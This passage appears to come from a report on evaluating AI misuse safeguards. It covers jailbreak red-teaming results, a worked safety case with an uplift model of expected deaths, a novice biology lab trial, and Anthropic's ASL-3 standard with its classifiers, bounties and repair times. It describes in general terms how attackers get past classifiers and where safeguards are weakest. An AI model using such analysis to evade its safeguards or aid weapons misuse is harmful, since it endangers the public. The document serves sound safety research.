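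A score on a fixed set of questions depends heavily on who wrote them and why. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public set of questions meant to stand in for weapons knowledge, and 100% of those from its own trial on planning a biological attack. Neither figure can be taken at face value. WMDP omits the most dangerous questions by design, so a well-aimed classifier should let many of its items through. The 100% covers only questions that Anthropic had thought of. Testing on a fixed set also doesn't involve rewording a question after a refusal, which is the first thing an attacker would try.

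Automated attacks partly fix that weakness, because software can rewrite each question in thousands of ways. Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and its safeguards blocked 99.7% of them. This is good evidence that those techniques no longer work, but weaker evidence about new techniques or other questions. About 30 examples still got through. Whether they share a technique matters more than the percentage, because an attacker who found a shared technique could use it repeatedly.

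The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses automated random search to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Where the search found none, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. The bound applies only to random search, so a person with a good idea might succeed for much less.

Third-party review can correct the developer's bias. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* acknowledges that government testers also bring knowledge companies lack, particularly of intelligence work and national security threats. (CAISI is the Institute's American counterpart.) How much reviewers can find depends on what the developer shows them. OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance.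 With that access, testers can tell whether an attack failed because a classifier stopped it or because the model didn't know the answer, whereas a reviewer with only an ordinary account may see the same refusal in both cases.

The Institute's access is voluntary. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with providing the access the Institute's tests needed, and either company could stop providing it. "Independently tested" can describe months of work with full access or a few days with a public product, so readers need to know which it was and whether the reviewers were free to publish their findings.

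According to GovAI, most current tests also focus on protections around the model itself and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. A developer may therefore have excellent evidence about its classifiers but almost none about whether a banned user can return under another name.

### Keeping the evidence current

Evidence about safeguards goes out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers learn. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute listed outside events that could make new tests necessary, including the discovery of new ways around safeguards and the release of new tools for building AI agents. The developer's own decisions can also make new tests necessary. Anthropic promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year, and before putting an existing model into a new product or letting customers fine-tune it.

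Reports from the public can fill the gaps between formal tests. The Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support programmes that invite anyone to report ways around a model's safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warn that sorting the reports can take a lot of work, and that developers need good basic security first. A company without enough staff to read the reports might not learn about a serious jailbreak until weeks after people start using it.

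### A justification without a pass mark

The Institute expected to revise the Principles as the field advanced, but its post introducing them still sets out the original five steps. The Institute's later work builds on them. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, introduces the paper by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the Institute. The paper works through the five steps in order, using an imaginary developer as its example.

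Anthropic published an assessment in a similar form that same month. Its report covers, in order, the standard, the threat model, a safeguards plan, evidence, a judgment of overall sufficiency and a plan for reassessment. Anthropic does not mention the Template in the report, and its own policy already required most of these parts, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The main limit of the Principles is that they call for a justification without setting a minimum standard. Suppose one developer requires its safeguards to withstand a novice for 10 hours and another requires 1,000. Both could follow all five steps honestly and conclude that their safeguards are sufficient. As a check, the Institute recommends that developers share the justification with outside experts and consider publishing a redacted version. Outsiders can then object to a 10-hour requirement, but nothing in the process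 stops the release.

The Institute had good reason not to set a pass mark. The right level of protection depends on how much damage a model could help cause, and a figure chosen in early 2025 might have been far too low for models in late 2026. Anthropic found it hard to set a precise target even for its own system, and settled for placing "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely attacks. But without a common figure, the company that wants to release a model also decides how much protection is enough.

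Others have since tried to supply a scale. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, although a company with a well-written policy can still have weak safeguards. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results from every layer and rate them against different threat actors. FAR.AI went further in August 2026 by publishing a minimal standard for safeguards alongside its leaderboard. Clymer and colleagues estimate risk from the effort red-teamers need to evade the safeguards, then compare the estimate with a threshold. Someone still has to set that threshold by deciding how much expected harm is tolerable.

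## A worked safety case that turns safeguard tests into a risk estimate

Suppose a developer's red-teamers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak. To estimate from this how many people might die if it releases the model, the developer has to make assumptions about who will attack, how often, and how long they will keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., May 2025) states all of these assumptions for a hypothetical developer.

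A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Aircraft and car makers now use it too.

### Arguing from inability and arguing from safeguards

A developer can argue that its model is unable to help with catastrophic misuse. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) puts this inability argument first among four ways to justify releasing an AI system. The evidence comes from testing the model for dangerous abilities with every safeguard switched off. If it cannot get a novice past the difficult steps in making a weapon, an attacker gains very little by jailbreaking it. The argument also covers theft, because a stolen copy is no more capable than the original. It depends on the tests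 having drawn out everything the model can do, and it no longer holds once a more capable model succeeds at the dangerous tasks.

The developer then has to base its argument on its safeguards. Shah and colleagues call this kind of argument a control safety case. It is harder to make because the evidence has to cover attackers' behavior as well as the model's abilities.

Clymer and colleagues start with an imaginary developer that has tested its assistant and found that, without safeguards, it would give attackers meaningful help. The developer wants to show that safeguards reduce the risk to that of a weaker model that would need none. It expresses the acceptable risk as a number, T, which could be expected deaths or dollars of damage per year.

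The paper considers only novices, and counts an effort as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The formulas don't specify the type of harm, but the examples are about someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

### Measuring how long it takes to evade the safeguards

The developer first needs a list of harmful requests. Threat experts write it to cover every stage of causing harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They hide the list from the team building the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to it. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use milder ones, but then has to justify the substitution.

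Red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil these requests in any order and any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unprotected model's answer). Red-teamers see their score and can submit again after five minutes. A real novice has no grader and could waste weeks acting on a wrong answer, so the test is likely to underestimate the safeguards.

Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. A tester might fulfil 2 requests in the first 30 hours, then find a method that works repeatedly and fulfil 20 in the next 10 hours. The developer combines the curves and extends them past the period it tested. The paper acknowledges that extending them reliably is difficult, and recommends continuing to test for as long as the model is in use.

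The developer tests account bans separately. If it kept banning its testers, they would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for weaknesses, and the results would depend heavily on luck. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, instead of banning them, and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. If replacing an account takes four days, a tester who would have been banned three times has 12 days added.

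The test must also account for the developer's daily retraining. A tester with a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list in an afternoon, before any retraining took effect, whereas the developer's experts judge that a novice could use at most three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The limit of three a day is plausible for someone working by hand in a laboratory, but much less so for a hacker whose software can act on hundreds of answers an hour.

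### The uplift model

The uplift model turns these times into expected harm. It compares a world without the assistant, one with an unprotected assistant and one with a safeguarded assistant. In each, the expected harm per year is:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| R | Expected harm per year | The formula |
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat experts |
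| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Threat experts |
| t | Time a novice spends on an attempt | Varies between attempts |
| f(t) | How common attempts of each length are | Threat experts |
| p(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds | Threat experts, tests of dangerous abilities, and the safeguard tests |

The integral is the average chance of success across attempts of every length. Multiplying it by *a* gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by *D* gives the expected damage.

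Only p(t) differs between the three worlds. It is p_none without the assistant, p_pre with the unprotected assistant and p_post with the safeguarded one. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

The paper prints p_pre in its equation for R_none, but by its definitions the term should be p_none. With p_pre, the formula would subtract the risk posed by an unprotected assistant, so the uplift from any assistant whose safeguards delayed attackers would be negative.

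In this model safeguards do nothing except cost attackers time. Let r be the number of requests that a novice has fulfilled, Q the number per day that the novice would get through with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) the total time spent evading safeguards to fulfil r requests. Then:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes 3 requests a day to an unprotected assistant, so 90 requests take 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the same requests take 90 days. The novice's chance of success after 90 days with safeguards therefore equals the chance after 30 days without them.

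### An example with ten attempts a year

The figures in this example are invented. Experts expect 10 attempts a year, each of which would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Most would-be attackers give up after a month, some last three months, and a few continue for a year. The safeguards triple the time everything takes.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it unprotected | Success with safeguards |
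|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **7.5** | **64** | **12.5** |

The last column follows from the tripling. With safeguards, a three-month attempt gets as far as a one-month attempt with the unprotected assistant, which succeeds 0.2% of the time. A year-long attempt gets as far as a four-month one. A one-month attempt gets only as far as a ten-day one, which is too short to succeed. Because there are three lengths of attempt, the integral becomes a sum, and the expected deaths with safeguards are 10 × 1,000 × (0.25 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.015) = 12.5.

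The assistant would add 56.5 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 5 with them, on top of the 7.5 that would happen anyway. If the developer has set T at 10 additional deaths a year, it can release the assistant only with the safeguards.

More than half of the 12.5 deaths come from the year-long attempts, although these are only one attempt in twenty. The estimate therefore depends most on how well the safeguards hold up against very persistent people, and a red-team exercise lasting a few weeks measures this worst. The assistant also passes only narrowly. If the safeguards only doubled the time needed, and the chances of success rose steadily between the figures in the table, the uplift would be at least 14 and the assistant would fail.

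### When the safeguards fail

Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak that the developer can't fix. The assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. The uplift rises from 5 towards 56.5, but only gradually, because novices still need time to carry out their attempts.

The paper's imaginary developer relies on that delay. It tests its safeguards before release and keeps testing them afterwards. If the results suggest risk will exceed T, it has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. The authors call the month arbitrary and say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

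The safety case uses a simulation to check whether a one-month response time is short enough. The simulation starts misuse attempts at random times, removes all safeguards on a chosen day, and records how often attempts succeed from then on. With the paper's example inputs, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month has time to spare.

The three months depend entirely on those inputs, so a developer can't use the paper's repair period without running the simulation on its own figures. In the invented example above, seven of the ten yearly attempts last one month. A novice who started on the day the jailbreak appeared would have an unprotected assistant throughout and finish a month later. One-month attempts alone would then account for 14 expected deaths a year, already above the threshold of 10, so a developer that took its full month would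 act too late.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. That seems optimistic for a jailbreak that makes the news, since some people who had given up might start again.

### The claims behind the estimate

The safety case itself is a tree of claims, in which each claim rests on the ones below it.

| Claim | Content | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise the risk of a class of harms above T | C1, C2 and C3 together |
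| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along one particular route | Experts' reading of tests of dangerous abilities |
| C2 | While the safeguards and procedures stay in place, the risk from that route stays below T | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects problems within a month of identifying them | Its written policies |
| C2.2 | The tests give a cautious estimate of risk one month ahead | The design of the tests, and expert judgement |
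| C2.3 | That estimate is below T | The result of the uplift model |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place or improve | The developer's commitments |

C2.2 divides into further claims, including that the list of requests is representative, that the testers are more skilled than real novices, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A critic can use the tree to identify exactly which step is weak. Much of the support is expert assessment, and C3 depends mainly on the developer keeping its commitments.

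C1 holds only if the assistant gives no dangerous help to trained scientists. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come sooner. If so, a developer could estimate the risk from novices accurately and still leave out most of the total risk.

Confidence in the conclusion also falls as it depends on more claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a seven-part fragment of an inability case for cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, which they thought would be very hard to achieve for judgements about the future. Clymer and colleagues' tree has 11 claims at its lowest level. If each had an independent 95% chance of being true, there would be a 57% chance that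 all 11 were true.

That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. Many of the claims are that an estimate is cautious, and caution in some estimates may offset too much optimism in another. Barrett and colleagues also point out that a case could support one claim with several different arguments, so that the claim would still have support if one argument failed.

### How far to trust the inputs

Nobody knows how many people will try to make a pandemic virus next year. Suppose the experts in the example can say only that there will be between 3 and 30 attempts, and that a successful attempt would kill between 300 and 3,000 people. The same safeguard tests then give an uplift of anywhere from 0.45 to 45 deaths a year, so whether a developer meets its own threshold could depend on which expert's estimates it uses.

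The model's comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than its absolute risk estimates. The safeguards in the example remove 91% of the uplift whatever the number of attempts and deaths, because both figures multiply every column equally. A developer could therefore use the model with some confidence to choose between two sets of safeguards, but still have little idea whether either is good enough.

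The guesses will not be corrected by experience any time soon. In the example, a successful attack happens on average once every 80 years with safeguards and once every 16 years without them, so ten years without one would be likely in both cases.

Later work deals with some of this uncertainty more openly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) collects a range from each expert instead of a single figure, then draws thousands of random combinations to produce a spread of possible risks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula that multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm for each route, then scales the result by how openly the developer releases the model. They calculate that to keep the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about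 1.5% of what a public service gives them. They chose the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any figure.

The paper's model also leaves out some ways AI could add to the danger. It uses the same number of attempts in all three worlds, so it doesn't account for the added risk if an assistant makes weapons seem achievable and tempts more people to try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between increases in an attack's chance of success, increases in the number of attacks, and the ability to hit larger, better-defended victims. The model by Clymer and colleagues covers only the chance of success.

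The model treats attempts as independent, but real attempts may not be. One attacker's published jailbreak helps the others, and a group that fails may pass on what it learned. If the average chance of success already allows for this, the model's expected number of deaths stays the same, but the successes come in clusters. Several attacks in one year could do far more damage than the same attacks spread over a century, because hospitals and vaccine makers would have to deal with them at once.

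The assumption that harm takes time matters most outside biology. Every part of the argument, from the two-week minimum to the one-month repair period, depends on the attacker needing weeks of help. Someone who needs only one working piece of malicious code could get it and use it within an hour. The authors say their approach is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. They also expect the approach to be difficult to apply where harm can happen in many ways, since no list of requests could represent them all. Both problems apply to much of cybercrime.

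### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Developers rarely have measurements of how much a model raises a novice's chance of success. The best public evidence comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial.

The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested something close to the unprotected assistant in the uplift model. Participants worked alone, without written procedures, on five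 tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that laboratories commonly use.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

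So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a small decrease and a large increase in the chance of success.

The pooled estimate is much smaller than the effects in the invented example, where the unprotected assistant multiplies expected deaths by more than eight. If it multiplied them by 1.4, it would add 3 deaths a year to the baseline of 7.5, and the developer could release it without safeguards. A multiplier of 2.62 would add about 12, which is too many for release without safeguards. But building a weapon takes many tasks. If AI made each of five tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the gains multiplied, the whole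 attempt would be more than five times as likely to succeed.

The trial also tested expert forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 people with strong forecasting records to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. This was nearly twice the actual figure for the internet group and five times the actual figure for the AI group. A developer that used such forecasts in an uplift model would have overestimated the danger, which is safer than underestimating it, but future forecasts could underestimate it.

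The result is much weaker evidence about the models available in late 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, including the wrong materials and method for one task. A 2026 model recommended the right ones. Bad advice evidently contributed to the novices' failures, along with the lack of hands-on skill that many people had blamed, which text can't easily teach. Newer models have been correcting the bad advice.

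Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Such results don't transfer directly to laboratory work. Before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), yet the participants who had access to o3 still mostly failed.

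Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. Developers need a new trial with current models before they can put a measured figure into the uplift model.

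### Objections to safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering tradition that AI researchers borrowed safety cases from, think the researchers left out the most important part, which is building the case from the first design until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because of thousands of design decisions, and test flights only add to the evidence. AI safety cases usually begin when the model is finished and argue that tests found nothing too alarming. Feakins and colleagues fear that this will produce "paper safety", documents that approve a decision already made.

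The criticism partly fits the example by Clymer and colleagues. They require testing and repair throughout a model's use, so their case doesn't end at release. But the case starts with a model that already has dangerous knowledge. They discuss removing dangerous material from the training data only in an appendix, as an alternative whose effectiveness is uncertain.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that asking researchers to write a case that a model is safe encourages them to look for reasons to believe it, particularly at a company that would release the model anyway. He proposes that companies instead publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents and broken commitments, and that outside experts review them.

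Greenblatt also considers the main argument against his proposal, which is that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a lack of evidence counts against release. With a risk report, a company that avoided looking for problems could truthfully say it had found none. He agrees that developers should carry the burden, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and release their models anyway. His compromise is to include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers can criticise it.

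Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the guesswork, calling their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none. They advise treating a conclusion with caution when it depends heavily on the model's details. That advice applies to the developer in the invented example, whose decision changes if safeguards double the time needed instead of tripling it. Choosing cautious figures throughout would help, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overdoing it would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

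Clymer is more confident about misuse than about other dangers. In replies collected in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, he says companies could already provide high assurance that their models won't help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards had withstood thousands of hours of skilled red-teaming, and a company can watch the black markets where attackers might buy jailbreaks. This is a reasonable argument for novices, who mostly can't find jailbreaks themselves. It is weaker for jailbreaks that circulate privately, because neither the company nor its testers would see them.

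He is less enthusiastic about asking companies to publish safety cases, which he calls "more work than it's worth". He expects most of their value to come from making researchers think more clearly. For near-term public policy, he agrees with Greenblatt and would rather have companies report the risks they observe than try to convince everyone that their systems are safe.

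## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for chemical and biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Unlike the imaginary developer described by Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic had no figure for the risk it would accept. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had set out what ASL-3 must achieve, and the company published two reports arguing that it had met the standard. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and critics dispute how much the new version still obliges it to do.

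### A precaution

For its first two and a half years, the policy required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated capability threshold. Earlier Claude models ran under ASL-2, which relied mainly on refusal training to prevent misuse. ASL-3 added a Deployment Standard against misuse of the released model and a Security Standard against theft of its weights. The weapons threshold that triggered ASL-3 was CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model reached this threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons.

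Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Results close to a threshold take longer to interpret, and Anthropic was still interpreting them at release. Under its policy, Anthropic could apply stricter safeguards than it knew were needed. It did so, partly to get practice with them, and kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if later tests showed that Opus 4 fell short of CBRN-3.

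In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial it had supported were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had "likely crossed" the successor to the CBRN-3 threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card.

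In 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard because it could not rule out that its model had crossed the capability threshold. This rule is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it is easier to follow because nobody can locate the threshold.

### The seven criteria

The Deployment Standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous abilities, and set seven criteria for showing this.

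| Criterion | What the policy asked for | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A compelling case that it has mapped the ways to misuse the model | A summary, with the details kept internal |
| Defence in depth | Layers that each catch what earlier ones miss | Refusal training, real-time classifiers on requests and answers, and slower monitoring afterwards |
| Red-teaming | Evidence that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Large exercises on earlier classifiers; automated tests and a bug bounty on newer ones |
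| Rapid remediation | Proof that it finds and repairs jailbreaks promptly | A retraining experiment and typical repair times |
| Monitoring | Evidence, specified in advance, that would show the risk is within the accepted range | A list of things to watch and a 30-day limit for corrective action |
| Trusted users | Rules for weaker safeguards, with other controls that give equal assurance | A description of how it vets and monitors exempt users |
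| Third-party environments | Documentation that the other criteria hold on partners' systems | A few lines, with the documentation kept internal |

Anthropic interpreted "robust" as requiring safeguards to pose "significant obstacles" to misuse, not to stop every attack. It argued that the policy's requirement for quick repairs made sense only if some attacks were expected to succeed. It acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly, as also covering unlikely routes to harm.

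The published evidence meets the monitoring criterion less well than the others. The policy called for evidence specified in advance, but the list of things to watch mostly lacks figures. For example, it includes whether universal jailbreaks are publicly available and whether enough people take part in the bug bounty, but not how many jailbreaks or how few participants would mean that the safeguards had failed.

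Anthropic withheld three kinds of material from the public version: company secrets, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analysis. The most important omission is the detailed threat models. Anthropic names some of the experts it consulted, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but doesn't say which weapons, or which steps in making them, it prioritised. Keeping this from attackers is sensible, but Anthropic trained its classifiers to match those threat models, so outsiders cannot check whether the classifiers cover the right subjects.

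### Attackers who need weeks of help

The summary of the threat model describes someone without expertise who needs dozens of answers from the AI model over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks that don't make the answers worse, and it calls these jailbreaks highly effective. It said the safeguards did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on isolated questions, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. At launch the new classifiers covered only biological weapons.

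The riskiest exclusion concerns short conversations. An attacker might get a good plan from the model in a day and then spend months carrying it out alone. Anthropic thought this less likely than an attack with continuing advice from the model, but said it could not be confident. If Anthropic is wrong, jailbreaks that work only briefly are much more dangerous than it assumed in its argument.

Anthropic considers seven ways an attacker might get help. The attacker could find a jailbreak online, invent one, buy one, abuse a vetted account, steal the weights, use a stolen copy that someone else has spread, or piece an answer together from innocent-looking questions. Anthropic treats the first as the most important, because in 2025 a simple internet search turned up universal jailbreaks for most AI models. It calls the others unlikely, and supports this mostly with arguments rather than measurements.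 For example, it argues that a jailbreak sold privately would have to stay hidden from everyone hunting for bounties.

Anthropic relies on the Security Standard to guard against the two theft routes. It introduced more than 100 new controls to meet the standard, including a second person's approval for access to the weights and early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The standard does not cover attacks by states that target the company specifically. It had also excluded sophisticated insiders working for a state, and on 14 May 2025, days before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic's claim to meet the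 standard is less impressive because it narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

### What the classifier tests found

The real-time classifiers are the main new defence in ASL-3. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training is based on a written "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, possibly acceptable but close to the threat model, and clearly acceptable. Anthropic generates artificial requests and answers for each group, then uses these examples to train the classifiers, which are language models, to block harmful exchanges and allow permitted ones.

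The first evidence came from an early version that Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). In an estimated 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so they built another. On 10,000 computer-generated attacks, the new version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. With it, the model refused 0.38 percentage points more of its real traffic and needed 23.7% more computation to run.

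Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their methods didn't carry over easily between questions, since the last answer took at least three hours even for people who already had the other seven. They also had an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, and they used at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question.

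These results are weaker evidence about Opus 4 than they seem, because its classifiers were smaller and covered biology rather than chemistry.

Anthropic also argued that a successful jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. It scored answers by how many important details they contained. Averaged over the eight questions, jailbroken answers that passed scored about 69% as high as an unprotected model's. Anthropic describes the unprotected scores as consistently much higher, but on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, 4.8 against 4.4. It concedes that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The scores therefore reflect how much detail participants needed to win the challenge, and an attacker who kept going might have got more detail.

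Anthropic tested the same idea more directly in a small trial. It gave 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than both other groups, while the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search.

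The comparison is suggestive, but eight people per group are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Technical faults also disrupted the jailbreak group's work and may explain some of its poor performance, although Anthropic gave the group an extra day to compensate. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do equally badly.

For the classifiers it was about to release, Anthropic relied more on automated tests. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of attacks saved from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the version that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This is reassuring evidence that the new classifiers, though smaller, were no worse at blocking known methods. Human testers still found several jailbreaks in the new system. Most of these produced badly degraded answers, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all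 of them.

Anthropic's products no longer work this way. The newer two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier they used as a baseline. Anthropic went further with its 2026 model, Claude Fable 5, by passing requests with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as those about virology, to an older model. The 2025 classifiers still matter because the current policy promises safeguards "at least as robust" as the originals.

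### Exemptions, bounties and repairs

Some scientists need the information that the classifiers block. Anthropic exempts them if their organisation passes a manual check of its legitimacy, security and record of following the rules. It still monitors exempt users and can switch the classifiers back on. An attacker who stole an exempt laboratory's access key would get past the classifiers without a jailbreak, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys. The same firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

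Anthropic also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reported universal jailbreaks. It calculates that the top reward comes to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needs 50 hours, but this assumes the tester succeeds. At the success rate of those 339 participants, the top reward would be worth about $300 on average for the whole effort. Very skilled people can expect better odds, but a black-market buyer could still outbid the programme, and Anthropic promised to watch for that.

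After learning of a jailbreak, Anthropic can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in one or two hours, though deploying it may take days. It expected to complete many fixes within 1 to 10 days. A flaw that required a new kind of defence could take weeks or months to fix.

Given how hard jailbreaks are to find and how quickly they can be fixed, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is the closest thing in its report to a measurable target. At that rate, an attacker working for 60 days would have between 6 and 12 days of access. The interruptions would seriously hinder an attacker who needs to ask new questions as each experiment fails, but would only slightly hinder one who can save up dozens of questions and ask them all in one day. Whether the target is adequate therefore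 depends on the assumption that attackers need continuing help over weeks, which Anthropic took from its experts and did not test.

The estimate also depends on the classifiers being switched on. Anthropic promised to keep checking that each of its products had them, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap, which the company disclosed in August 2026.

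Anthropic has since changed how it looks for weaknesses. It set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all its bounty hunters combined, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. It set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Automation lets Anthropic test every new version without recruiting hundreds of people.

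### From fixed standards to "a strong argument"

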